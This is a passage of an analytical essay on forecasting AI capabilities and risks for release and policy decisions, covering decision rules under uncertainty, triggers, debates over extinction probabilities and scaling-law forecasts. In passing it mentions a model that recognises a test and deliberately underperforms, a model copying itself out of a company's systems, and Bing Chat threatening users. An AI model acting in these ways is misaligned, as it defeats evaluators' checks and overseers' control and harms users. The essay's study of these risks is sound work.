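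Skilled testers can do much better than a fixed list of prompts if their methods distinguish dangerous models from safe ones. Kaur describes a testing campaign that gets harmful output from 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. If one such campaign gets no harmful output from a model, that is as informative as about 4,400 clean prompts from a list on which a dangerous model produces harmful output once in 1,000 prompts. A campaign that succeeds against 90% of both kinds of model provides no information. These calculations assume that the trials are roughly independent. A model that recognises a test and deliberately does badly could make all of them misleading.

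### Choosing without a single probability

Sometimes a developer has to decide before any test can show whether the probability is above the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.02 and the evidence is consistent with any probability from 0.001 to 0.03.

The developer could act on its best guess as if it were correct, as the philosopher John Broome recommends for climate policy. The main worry, which Mogensen and Thorstad (2020) describe in *Tough enough?*, is that a policy that looks best on one guess may be disastrous on another that the evidence also allows. With a best guess of 0.015, releasing without safeguards saves the developer 5 on average. If the true probability is 0.03, the developer loses 10 on average, which may be tolerable. But if the evidence had allowed probabilities up to 0.3, the developer would have risked an average loss of 280 to save 5.

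Other rules do not need a best guess. One is to choose the option whose worst expected cost is lowest. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) traces this kind of worst-case reasoning, known as maximin, to the statistician Abraham Wald in 1950. Another is to choose the option with the smallest worst-case regret. An option's regret is how much more it costs than the best option at the same probability.

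| | Cost at p = 0.001 | Cost at p = 0.03 | Worst expected cost | Worst expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release without safeguards | 1 | 30 | 30 | 10 |
| Release with safeguards | 20 | 20 | 20 | 19 |

A developer that minimises its worst expected cost adds the safeguards, because 20 is less than 30. A developer that minimises its worst expected regret releases the model without them. If it added them and p were really 0.001, it would have spent 20 to avoid an expected harm of 1. That regret of 19 is larger than the regret of at most 10 from leaving them out. Both developers agree about the evidence and the costs, but only the second counts wasted spending on safeguards as a loss to avoid.

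Here the regret rule favours safeguards when the midpoint of the range is above the threshold, and the midpoint of 0.001 and 0.03 is 0.0155. *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo* (2024) finds a similar result for a different choice between two policies. The rule is easy to use, but a developer that refused to name a probability acts as if it had named the midpoint, for which it has no evidence.

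Climate economists often use the regret rule, which *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025) describes as less conservative than maximin. The rule can still favour strong action. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) calculates how far each candidate policy would fall short of the best one under different climate and economic models, then chooses the policy whose largest shortfall is smallest. As its title indicates, accounting for disagreement between models leads to faster emissions cuts.

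A common objection to worst-case rules is that any imaginable disaster can determine the decision, however unlikely it is. The worst possible loss is 1,000 if the developer releases without safeguards and 20 if it releases with them. A developer that compares only these outcomes will add safeguards even when the chance of danger is one in a million and the expected harm is $1,000. Only a test result that ruled out the danger completely could change its decision. *Using Ordinal Voting* describes a similar case, in which a planner who follows maximin always keeps the existing policy, whatever the evidence shows.

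To avoid this problem, the developer should consider only probabilities that are consistent with the evidence and compare expected costs across those, as in the table. How much an imaginable disaster counts then depends on how likely the evidence allows it to be. If better tests reduced the top of the range from 0.03 to 0.015, the worst expected cost of releasing without safeguards would fall to 15, and the worst-case rule would favour releasing without them.

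This reply answers the objection as long as the evidence rules out some values of p. If the developer knows almost nothing, the range might be 0 to 1, and both rules would then favour safeguards whatever the reason for the developer's ignorance. Mogensen and Thorstad also object that the most extreme probabilities have too much influence. If nine testers put p below 0.01, a tenth puts it at 0.03, and the evidence does not rule out the tenth estimate, the worst-case rule uses that estimate alone. The regret rule uses both ends of the range but ignores everything between them.

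Neither rule is clearly correct, but a developer only has to choose between them when they lead to different decisions. It then has to decide whether it would rather risk wasted safeguards or additional harm. If a developer published its forecast range, estimated losses and decision rule, outsiders could at least see which of the three they dispute.

### Plans that can survive a wrong forecast

The developer may also do better by first releasing the model to a small group of customers. Suppose this costs 8 in lost sales, exposes the public to a tenth of the harm, and reveals whether the model is dangerous. If it is, the developer adds safeguards before the wider release. The expected cost is 8 + p × (100 + 20), or 8 + 120p.

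Over the range from 0.001 to 0.03, this staged release costs at most 11.6 on average. Its maximum regret is 7.1, compared with 18.4 for an immediate release without safeguards and 19 for one with them. Both rules now favour it. The staged release is the best of the three options at any probability between about 0.009 and 0.1, so a forecast of 0.01 to 0.04, which was too uncertain to choose between the original two, is now precise enough. However, this advantage depends on learning something during the limited release. If the first customers never try anything that would reveal the danger, the developer has spent 8 and still faces the original choice.

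Robust decision making, a method developed at RAND, makes this search for better options systematic. As Lempert (2019) explains in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, it uses computers to test strategies against a very large number of possible futures instead of trying to improve predictions. In an early example described by Mogensen and Thorstad, David Robalino and Robert Lempert compared carbon taxes, subsidies for energy-saving technology, and a combination of the two. They built a model of the economy and limited each uncertain quantity to a plausible range. They then chose 1,611 combinations of values to represent the possibilities, identified the five quantities that mattered most to the decision, and calculated each policy's regret as those five varied.

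The result was a set of conditions rather than a single forecast. The combined policy could do better than taxes alone if people's preferences differed and either the technologies became more productive at larger scale or people learned about them by using them. The method's last step is to search for futures in which the recommended policy fails and, if there are any, to improve the policy. An AI developer could similarly ask which combinations of attacker skill, safeguard failure and model improvement would make a staged release go badly.

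Mogensen and Thorstad have several doubts about the method. It usually recommends options that do acceptably well in a wide range of futures. But saying that an option does well in "most" futures requires counting them, and counting them equally looks a lot like assigning them equal probabilities. A rule that requires only acceptable results might also permit a policy that is worse than an alternative in every future. And the method was too new to have a record of good long-term decisions. For AI, such modelling is still "much more illustrative than comprehensive", according to *tactical and operational exploratory modeling for ai*.

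RAND's recent advice on AI is less mathematical. Sarma and colleagues examine a common argument that governments should plan for very capable AI to arrive soon, because preparing too little would do more harm than preparing too much. They acknowledge that being unprepared could be disastrous and that early spending on expertise and monitoring would be useful in any case. But they add that badly designed rules could favour large companies, obstruct defensive uses of AI and discourage research without anyone noticing the loss. Without limits, the argument could justify almost any precaution. They therefore recommend starting with measures that are useful whenever advanced AI arrives, such as technical expertise and the ability to evaluate models.

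They do accept the argument for security, where they advise governments to assume the shorter of the plausible timelines. This fits the formula because evaluation infrastructure costs little relative to the harm it might help to prevent, so C/L is low and a small probability is enough to justify it. The same reasoning would not automatically justify withholding a useful model, where C is much higher.

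Forethought's *Broad Timelines* warns against two ways of responding to a wide forecast. One is to pick whichever plausible date is most convenient, like a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and assumes it won't. The other is to wait for the uncertainty to go away, which may not happen until the event is already under way. The essay recommends hedging, which means preparing for early arrival somewhat more than its probability alone would suggest. But it warns that people who already work on AI risk may be going beyond hedging and betting on early arrival.

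### Triggers, and how they fail

Robust plans usually include triggers, which are observations that prompt people to reconsider the plan. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners should revise any assumption that advanced AI is far away if AI systems complete several-week software projects on their own or substantially automate more than half of AI research. The right trigger depends on the plan's purpose. Governments can adjust some employment policies in response to measured job losses, but they should base security measures on what tests before release show a model can do.

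Whether a trigger should force a particular response is more controversial. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) proposes that public bodies set "if-then" rules in advance, so that certain capabilities or incidents automatically lead to tighter access, independent review or suspension. It combines these rules with reviews every three or six months and a classification of uses that accounts for how easily people can reverse a mistake. Xavier synthesized the proposal from existing work and has not tested it.

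Sarma and colleagues warn against automatic "trip wires". They point out that AI systems have passed many milestones that once seemed remarkable, including professional examinations, without any dramatic change in policy. They also argue that the right threshold is hard to specify in advance, that people dispute its meaning when a model reaches it, and that the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully foresee. These are good reasons not to fix every detail of a response. But governments may have done little about past milestones because they had not committed to doing anything, which would be an argument for trip wires. A developer could take a middle course by committing to a temporary response, such as limiting access for 30 days, and using that time to decide what to do next.

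In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) proposes that developers, cloud companies and governments file their if-then plans with a public authority. Each plan would state what would trigger action, how the organisation would respond and what resources it had set aside. An organisation might also have to post a bond and lose it if it failed to act. Mengesha argues that people who cannot agree on the probability of a disaster can still tell one another how they would respond to signs of it. The plans would also cover situations for which current company policies have no trigger, such as a model that copies itself out of a company's systems but fails to improve itself.

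A trigger can easily come too late. In the earlier example, successive models, six months apart, broke into 3, 8, 17 and 30 practice systems. Suppose the developer needs stronger safeguards at 50, and they take nine months to build. If it waits for a score of 30 before starting, the next model could arrive six months later with a score of 53, three months before the safeguards are ready. If it had started at 17, the safeguards would have been ready three months before that model, but the developer would have had much less reason to think it would need them. Triggers reduce the need for forecasts but do not remove it, because somebody still has to predict how long after the warning the danger will arrive. Sarma and colleagues concede that if the shortest credible timelines are right, many of the preparations they recommend may not be ready in time.

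Mengesha describes other ways triggers fail. False alarms reduce trust in them and create pressure to relax the standards, while missed warnings allow harm to build up. Monitoring costs money every year, and without steady funding it can decline into occasional check-ins that give no warning. Companies also have reason to resist precise triggers, because vague ones leave them more freedom when they negotiate with regulators and competitors. Some commitments also allow exceptions. Anthropic's policy, for instance, allows the company to lower its required safeguards if another developer passes the same capability threshold without them.

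Even a well-timed trigger is useless if the developer can no longer act on it. The staged release was attractive because the developer could still add safeguards afterwards, which it cannot do once it has published the weights. In the example, if monitoring cost 8, publishing the weights and then monitoring for danger would cost 8 + 1,000p, which is worse than publishing without monitoring at every probability. A developer that wants to publish weights therefore has to learn what it can beforehand, and a further test is most valuable just before release.

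## Whether weakly grounded forecasts can justify public action

A forecast that is good enough for a company's own decision may be too weak to justify a law. A developer that adds safeguards because of a weak forecast mostly spends its own money, whereas a government that orders every developer to add them imposes expenses and restrictions on other people, including some who will not believe the forecast. The sharpest argument about this concerns forecasts of human extinction, which are much harder to defend than forecasts of what next year's model can do. But the reasons they are hard to defend can be used to test any forecast.

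### Three ways to defend a probability

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the Princeton researchers Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that a state cannot legitimately limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A policymaker who acts on a probability therefore has to explain it to the public, especially when the policy imposes a large burden that falls more heavily on some groups. If a government stopped companies from publishing model weights, for instance, everyone who benefits from open models could fairly ask how the probability was estimated.

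Narayanan and Kapoor know of only three ways a forecaster can justify a forecast. The forecaster can point to similar past cases, a trusted model of how the event would come about, or a personal record of good forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that all three fail for human extinction caused by AI.

Insurers estimate a driver's chance of an accident from records of similar drivers. Those drivers form the reference class, the set of past cases from which a forecaster estimates the probability of a new one. There is never one correct reference class, but for car accidents the choice might change the estimate by about 20%, which insurers can tolerate. Choosing one is harder for political events. No country had left the euro by 2015, so anyone forecasting whether Greece would leave had to decide which other kinds of event were comparable. Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, suggested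 failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements and forced changes of currency. For extinction caused by AI, forecasters have tried animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these helps to estimate whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which is where most of the uncertainty lies.

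A trusted model can make up for a lack of observed cases. Nobody has seen an asteroid impact big enough to threaten humanity, yet scientists can estimate how often one should occur. They have observed thousands of small impacts, know how the frequency falls as the energy rises, and can extend that relation to larger impacts. They use data from nuclear weapons tests and a few assumptions from physics to estimate how much energy would throw up enough dust to darken the sky and ruin farming worldwide. The risk is then the frequency of impacts above that energy.

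The asteroid calculation works because an asteroid is a purely physical system, whereas extinction through AI would depend on inventions, companies and governments. To estimate how much computing power human-level AI would need, some forecasters assume that it needs about as much as a human brain, then make further assumptions about how much computation a brain performs. Narayanan and Kapoor consider these assumptions far weaker than those in the asteroid calculation, and none of them concerns whether people would lose control of AI.

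Without past cases or a model, a forecaster can only offer a personal judgement and ask people to trust their record. These judgements vary widely. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a high estimate from the AI experts was at least 100 times a low one from the specialist forecasters. A good record would help people choose between forecasts if it covered similar events. But few people would prepare for an alien landing just because someone who had called every recent election correctly predicted one within a year.

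Extinction forecasts also take decades to check, and nobody could check them if extinction happened. Researchers have tried to avoid the wait by rewarding forecasters for predicting one another's forecasts. This worked well for forecasts of the effects of Covid-19 policies. Narayanan and Kapoor object that forecasters may stay close to the medians published after earlier rounds, so their forecasts could converge even if they have learned nothing new.

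### A forecaster who never goes below 1%

A long record of forecasting ordinary events also reveals very little about a forecaster's skill with rare ones. Narayanan and Kapoor show this with a calculation that uses two common scores. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so a score closer to zero is better. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so a lower score is better. A forecaster who gives 70% to an event that happens gets a logarithmic score of ln 0.7 ≈ −0.36 and a Brier score of (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09.

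Suppose two forecasters, F and G, answer separate sets of questions. The true probabilities in each set are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and both forecasters know them all. F always states the true probability. G does the same but never goes below ε = 0.01, so G gives 1% to a one-in-a-million event. F is the better forecaster by construction. How many questions would it take for F to have a 95% chance of scoring better?

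1. The two behave differently only when the true probability is below 1%, which is 1% of the time.
2. On those questions, G does worse on average by ε/4 = 0.0025 under the logarithmic score and by ε²/3 ≈ 0.000033 under the Brier score.
3. Averaged over all questions, the gap is a hundred times smaller, at 0.000025 and 0.00000033.
4. Luck makes individual scores vary, with a variance of roughly 0.1. Over N questions, luck therefore moves a forecaster's average by about √(0.1/N), which must be much smaller than the gap for the gap to show.

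The number of questions needed grows as 1/ε⁴ for the logarithmic score and 1/ε⁶ for the Brier score. With ε = 0.01, that gives about a hundred million and a trillion questions, or about two billion and two trillion once the constants are included. No forecaster will ever answer that many, and Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody could detect a systematic tendency to overestimate small risks.

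That conclusion depends on giving F and G different questions. If they answer the same ones, their scores are identical whenever the true probability is above 1%, so luck on those questions cancels out. By the same method, about 100,000 shared questions are then enough under either score. If every question has a true probability below 1%, about 1,000 are enough. G would forecast 1% each time, which implies ten events among the 1,000, but only about five would happen.

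A tournament organiser could collect 1,000 questions about unlikely events such as bank failures, earthquakes and election upsets, but nobody can collect that many with known answers that resemble extinction from AI. The calculation therefore adds less than it seems to. It shows that a good general forecasting record is no evidence of skill with rare events, but nobody can build a better record without similar cases.

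Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the scores push estimates upwards. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to estimate high. Suppose a forecaster thinks the right probability is equally likely to be one in a million, one in 10,000 or one in 100. The best single answer is the mean, about 0.34%, which is 34 times the middle figure. A reader who takes 0.34% for the forecaster's typical belief will be misled, but it is still the right number for comparing expected losses, which also depend on the mean.

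Their second reason to suspect inflated estimates is who makes them. Many people go into AI research because they believe AI can change the world, and anyone who believes that can reasonably fear a change for the worse. People who already worry about extinction from AI may also be more inclined to become forecasters. This is plausible for the groups they describe, but they deliberately leave aside reasons why forecasters might guess too low.

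### Which tests a capability forecast passes

Narayanan and Kapoor criticize only the use of extinction probabilities in public policy. They don't object to such forecasts as an academic activity, and they accept that companies and other private decision-makers may find them helpful. They also accept forecasts of capability milestones. Such milestones are neither unique nor especially rare, so someone who has predicted several correctly will probably do well on the next.

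Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI milestones mean much. In 2024, more than 1,300 people on the forecasting website Metaculus gave a combined 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with that estimate because the question's detailed terms defined a match as performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. They disagreed that it should make AI a global priority, because exam scores measure too little of what people take them to measure (a lack of construct validity) to show even whether AI will replace workers. Narrowing a question can make it easier to settle, but the answer may then be of little use to a government.

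The three tests give different results for different forecasts about the same model. Suppose the developer with 100 practice systems, whose rule requires stronger safeguards at 50 break-ins, forecasts whether its next model will reach 50. Its earlier models are an obvious reference class, though they provide only four scores. It has no forecasting model as trustworthy as the asteroid calculation, because the curves that fit those four scores predict different values for the fifth. Forecasters can build a track record on such questions, however, because the answers arrive in months and the probabilities are not tiny. If two forecasters answer the same questions, and one says 70% where the other correctly says 50%, about 70 questions give the better forecaster a 95% chance of scoring higher. The field still has few such records.

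It would be harder for the developer to forecast whether the model could break into a well-protected company, because few earlier models have come close and people may disagree about whether a given attempt counts as a success. If the developer forecasts whether the release will cause a disaster within a year, it is in nearly the same position as the extinction forecasters, with no similar cases to draw on and no quick way to build a track record. To justify a restriction, a government usually needs something like this last forecast. It may have good evidence that a model will pass a test but much weaker evidence about the harm that would follow.

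### Replies in defence of the numbers

A reader objected in a comment on the essay that uncertainty works in both directions. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and would probably increase the risk of extinction. It is unclear how they can know this if nobody can estimate that risk. They promised to make the case in a later essay, and a claim about direction needs less support than a claim about size. But they have no past cases, trusted model or record to support it either. They recommend policies that would be beneficial on balance even if the risk were negligible. The commenter adds, reasonably, that they should also be beneficial if the risk is high.

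According to another comment, the numbers are also hard to trust because AI has no obvious "no precautions" baseline from which to measure the effect of a new rule. A forecaster can estimate the risk from an asteroid assuming no human action, and then ask what a deflection programme would change. But AI exists only because people build it, and companies work on controlling their models as an ordinary part of making a product that sells.

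In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Molly Hickman (2024), who worked at Metaculus, defends stating probabilities. She points out that everybody makes claims about the future, and that people who avoid numbers use words such as "negligible" that readers interpret very differently. Numbers also let others see how a forecaster's view changes. In December 2021, Metaculus forecasters gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. The figure rose to 45% by late January and 70% on 11 February, while newspapers were still publishing confident articles on both sides. Russia invaded on 24 February. This forecast was useful, but wars have a reference class and this question had an answer within weeks, so Narayanan and Kapoor could accept it without changing their view of extinction forecasts.

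Hickman's argument about accountability is stronger, and one of her own examples unintentionally supports it. She imagines someone who puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million, gives a 1% chance to an AI-assisted cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day, and would raise the extinction risk to one in a thousand if the attack happened. These numbers are inconsistent, because the chance of an attack followed by extinction would be 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000, which is ten times the total risk this person started with. If the person had said "negligible", "unlikely" and "more worried" instead, nobody could have found the mistake. Numerical probabilities can be checked this way even if no outcome ever shows how accurate they were. However, the check only exposes contradictions, so it would miss made-up numbers that are consistent with each other.

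Others argue that a rough estimate is enough to justify action when the stakes are this high. According to *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, even a 1% chance of developing, within a decade, a technology that humanity might not survive calls for urgent investigation and investment in precautions. The argument requires only that nobody can confidently put the chance lower, and a person who considers all such estimates baseless has little basis for doing so. But the conclusion is also modest, since it leaves open what form the response should take, and a research programme restricts nobody's freedom.

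### The evidence dilemma

Governments have the same difficulty with less remote dangers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls it the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks is slow to appear and hard to assess. A government that acts too early may entrench ineffective or harmful measures, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society unprotected.

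Bengio and colleagues trace the dilemma to two kinds of gaps in knowledge. Nobody knows certain things, such as how a model's test results will carry over to real use, and only developers know others, including what data they trained on and which safety problems came up during development. Slow institutions make both gaps worse, since the best systems improve from month to month and major laws typically take years.

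Rules based on training compute, the amount of computing power used to train a model, show how early action can go wrong. Some governments set training compute thresholds to decide which models need closer attention. Developers then found ways to improve a model by letting it do more computation while it answers, so a model can now become more capable without crossing a threshold.

Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations, but Xavier concludes from the dilemma that public bodies should act on the best evidence available, state what they don't know, watch the results and revise. This is sensible, but it assumes that better evidence will emerge. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that it often won't unless governments require it, and that the evidence that does emerge is biased.

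Part of the bias comes from what companies choose to publish. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users. Microsoft fixed the product but never published a report on the technical and organisational choices behind the behaviour, so other developers could not learn from it. Casper and colleagues also quote legal advice that warns companies against writing down dangers, because an opposing lawyer could use the document in court. If a company follows this advice, its records will contain less evidence of risk than its engineers have.

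It is also easier to find evidence of harms that have already happened. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine missions before it broke apart in 1986, and those successes helped engineers to discount warnings. Nine successes are weak evidence of safety, since even a shuttle with a one-in-four chance of failure on each flight would complete nine flights about 7.5% of the time (0.75⁹). A few harmless releases are equally weak evidence that a developer's next, more capable model will be safe.

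Casper and colleagues compare calls for more evidence with the tobacco and fossil fuel industries' campaigns to delay regulation. The comparison is fair as a warning about motives but less convincing as an argument about extinction, because tobacco companies disputed harms that researchers had already documented, and nobody has documented anything comparable for loss of control over AI. It fits better when a developer withholds worrying test results.

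Casper and colleagues respond by distinguishing two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, for example by forbidding certain uses. Process regulation governs how they do it, for example by requiring them to register large models, assess risks, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. They argue that poor evidence can justify postponing substantive rules but is a reason to introduce process rules, which produce the missing evidence. They list 15 process measures. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had adopted 14 at least in part, and the United Kingdom had adopted one, a national institute for studying AI risks.

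A bad proxy does less harm when a government uses it to require registration than when it uses it to ban models. Training compute is a poor guide to danger, so a ban on models above a compute threshold would include some harmless ones. If the government required registration above the same threshold, the mistake would mean extra paperwork for a few companies.

Casper and colleagues are closer to the researchers they criticise than their criticism suggests. In 2024, Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors, including Narayanan, wrote that risks should meet a "high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. That condition does not rule out policies that impose little burden or can be reversed. Casper and colleagues complained, with some justification, that the group's proposed milestones, such as a taxonomy of risks, were too vague for anyone to know when they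 had been met.

The proposals have since become more specific. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) calls for mechanisms that generate evidence. Supporters of evidence-based policy, including Bommasani, now want governments to encourage testing before release, require large developers to publish more about their safety practices, monitor harms after release and protect outside researchers from legal threats. Most of these measures are similar to those Casper and colleagues listed.

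Bommasani and like-minded researchers still insist more firmly on marginal risk, the risk that AI adds to what people can already do with tools such as search engines. If a model only repeats instructions that anyone can find online, restricting it achieves little. Casper and colleagues accept the idea but note that estimates of future marginal risk will always be partly speculative, so a government that waits for a firm figure may wait indefinitely.

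### Who has to prove what

Nearly everyone in this dispute asks for stronger justification when a measure is more burdensome. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want to restrict freedom, and ask for less justification when the stakes are lower, as in preparing for economic disruption. Bommasani's group applies its high standard only to policies that commit a government heavily. Casper and colleagues accept uncertainty as a reason to delay a ban, but not as a reason to delay a reporting rule.

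The formula for the decision threshold gives the same result. As before, the figures are invented and in millions of dollars. Suppose a dangerous model would cause harm of 1,000. A disclosure rule costs 0.1 and leads to decisions that prevent 5% of the harm, so it is worthwhile when the probability of danger is above 0.1 / (0.05 × 1,000) = 0.2%. A ban costs 100 and prevents all the harm, so it is worthwhile above 100 / 1,000 = 10%. If the evidence can only place the probability between 0.5% and 5%, the whole range is above the first threshold and below the second, so the evidence justifies the disclosure rule but not the ban.

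This approach fails when the possible harm is extinction. If the harm were a million times larger, the threshold for the ban would fall from 10% to one in ten million. No evidence about AI can distinguish one in ten million from zero, so anyone who accepts the calculation will support almost any restriction, however burdensome. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this with Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of God's existence makes belief rational because the reward is infinite. Their demand for a publicly defensible probability prevents such a calculation from deciding policy. Their opponents answer that it also prevents action against a real danger that has no precedent. Further testing of models will not settle this disagreement, which is about whether very high stakes can justify acting on a poorly grounded probability.

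For capability forecasts, where the possible harm is large but limited, the remaining dispute is mostly about who should bear the burden of proof. Narayanan and Kapoor treat release as the default and restriction as what needs to be justified. But a release can also harm people who never agreed to it. Bengio and colleagues describe this as a market failure, because companies do not pay for much of the harm their products might do to others. The developer also holds most of the evidence. If the government must prove danger while the developer can keep its test results private, restriction will be very hard to justify even when the model is dangerous.

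Casper and colleagues would address this by requiring documentation and disclosure from developers. They expect two objections. The first is that disclosure will lead to stricter rules later. They reply that it would do so only by persuading people, which is the purpose of evidence. The second is that the requirements would burden developers. They consider the burden light, partly because the largest companies have already promised to do much of what would be required.

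The second reply is too quick for at least one item, an independent assessment of each major model. If outside testers need 20 working days, the developer may lose a month of sales. The requirement's effect depends on whether the developer may release the model on schedule when the assessment is unfinished. If it may, and the results can be published later, the rule mainly produces information, and weak forecasts are enough to justify it. If the developer has to wait, the rule restricts release, and the government needs a better answer to people who reject its forecast.

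## Forecasts from trends and scaling laws

Trend forecasts are the easiest capability forecasts for outsiders to check, because the data and the arithmetic are often public. The forecaster must use judgement to choose a measure of capability, fit a curve to its past values and extend the curve to a later date or a larger model. In the earlier practice-systems example, several curves fitted the past scores but gave different forecasts. A longer record makes it easier to choose a curve, but the forecaster still has to decide what to measure and which years to include.

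### Predicting text and performing tasks

Scaling laws work best for a quantity that users never see. Developers first train a language model to predict the next fragment of a text, over a huge collection of documents. The model's loss is its average error at this, which is low when it gives a high probability to the text that actually comes next. Researchers usually describe the loss with a formula of this form:

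L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters (the model's weights), D is the amount of training text, and researchers estimate the other values from experiments. E is the irreducible loss, which remains however large the model gets because nobody can predict text perfectly. If α and β are both 0.3, doubling N and D removes about 19% (1 − 2^−0.3) of the loss above E, and doubling them again removes about 19% of what is left. Each doubling takes about four times as much computing power, since that grows with N × D.

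Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, studied whether small experiments can reveal this law. They fitted it to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested its predictions on models with up to 268 million. The result depended mostly on how thoroughly they tuned the training settings, such as the learning rate. When they tried 4 combinations of settings at each size and kept the best, they saw no law. With 64 combinations the law appeared but predicted poorly, and with 256 it predicted accurately. Small models are harder to tune, so a forecaster who finds no trend among them may not have tuned them enough.

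The law became less reliable further from the data. When Lourie and colleagues repeated the estimate with independent samples of 128 training runs, their values of E varied widely, and E was the quantity they could estimate least precisely. This affected their comparison of two ways of arranging a model's internal layers. The first arrangement was better at the sizes they tested. The same experiments supported opposite forecasts for very large models: the first stayed better at every larger size if both arrangements had the same E, but the second eventually overtook it if each could have its own.

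Even with a perfect forecast of the loss, a developer would not know whether a model can break into a computer. Lourie and colleagues rely on earlier evidence that models with equal loss have similar abilities when trained on the same text. That is enough for choosing between two designs, because a lower loss is better whatever abilities come with it. But a developer can't use it to predict which abilities will come with a loss that no model has reached yet, and the relation no longer holds when the developer changes the training text.

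### How many tasks follow a smooth curve

To predict performance on a particular task, forecasters need a second curve that relates the loss to the task score. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) checked how often this curve is simple. They used results from a team led by Samir Gadre, which had trained models of different sizes on several collections of text and tested them on 46 standard tasks. For each task, Lourie and colleagues checked whether the score changed linearly with a simple transformation of the loss.

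Scores improved predictably as the loss improved on 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39%. On the others, scores got worse as the loss improved, changed direction, varied too much to show a clear curve, or showed no trend. Some followed a pattern the paper calls "breakthrough", in which scores stay flat and then climb steeply. This pattern is the most worrying for dangerous capabilities, since a series of low scores would give no warning of the climb.

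The 39% is a rough figure because Lourie, Hu and Cho sorted the curves by shape and gave no numerical cut-off, so another team might count differently. They also counted S-shaped curves as failures because these are hard to extrapolate, but a forecaster can often fit one once the climb has begun. The other 61% of tasks are therefore not necessarily impossible to forecast.

Their other comparisons are harder to dismiss. A second team had used ten of the same tasks with slightly different models and test formats. On the multiple-choice test CommonsenseQA, the second team's models improved smoothly, while the scores of Gadre's models changed direction. The teams had used different numbers of answer choices, among other things. On the yes-or-no test BoolQ, the second team's results showed no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of losses.

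The text used to measure loss mattered too. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, models trained on one collection of text looked better than models trained on another when the researchers measured loss on web pages. The order reversed when they measured it on computer code. A developer therefore can't assume that a scaling law from somebody else's experiment applies to its own model.

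### Whether a better measure removes the jumps

Some sudden jumps come from how testers score a task. Suppose a cyberattack has ten steps, all of which must succeed, and a model has the same independent chance of completing each one.

| Chance of completing each step | Chance of completing the whole attack |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |

Testers who record only completed attacks see almost no progress until the model is quite good at each step, and then a rapid rise, even though its success at individual steps improves steadily throughout. Rylan Schaeffer and two colleagues showed in 2023 that some apparent jumps in language models' abilities disappear when researchers change the measure.

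According to *Small-Scale Experiments*, well-chosen measures reduce the irregularity in capability trends without eliminating it. The forecaster must also convert a smoother measure, such as success per step, into the chance of a complete attack, because that is what the developer wants to know. If an attack has ten independent steps and the forecaster predicts 90% success per step but the model reaches 95%, the chance of a complete attack is 60% instead of 35%. Recording partial progress is still worthwhile, since it can show that a model is improving while its score for complete attacks is close to zero.

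### Back-tests and dated predictions

A forecaster can test a method by hiding the later part of the record and predicting it from the earlier part. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) did this in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*. They compared six methods, each starting from either a model's release date or the computing power used to train it. Two methods predicted the test score directly, while the other four first predicted a general measure of ability and then converted it into a score. That measure was either the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and pick the better one, or PC-1, a weighted combination of scores on several tests, chosen to capture as much of the difference between models as possible.

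They divided 38 models into four groups by release date. They fitted each method to the first group and predicted the second, then used the first two to predict the third, and so on. The table gives the typical error for the leading models, in percentage points.

| Method | From training compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Straight to the test score | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through the Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
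| Through PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The release date probably worked well because it reflects better training methods as well as more computing power. But the errors cover short periods, some of only two months, and few leading models were available to test. Pimpale and colleagues acknowledge that they have little evidence about how the methods perform over longer periods.

They then used release dates and Elo ratings to predict scores for January 2026. On SWE-bench Verified, in which models fix real software bugs, they expected 54% with a simple harness and 87% with the best available elicitation. Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, about six points below the higher forecast. That forecast was fairly accurate, especially since most of the models it was based on predated "reasoning" models, which do much more computation before they answer.

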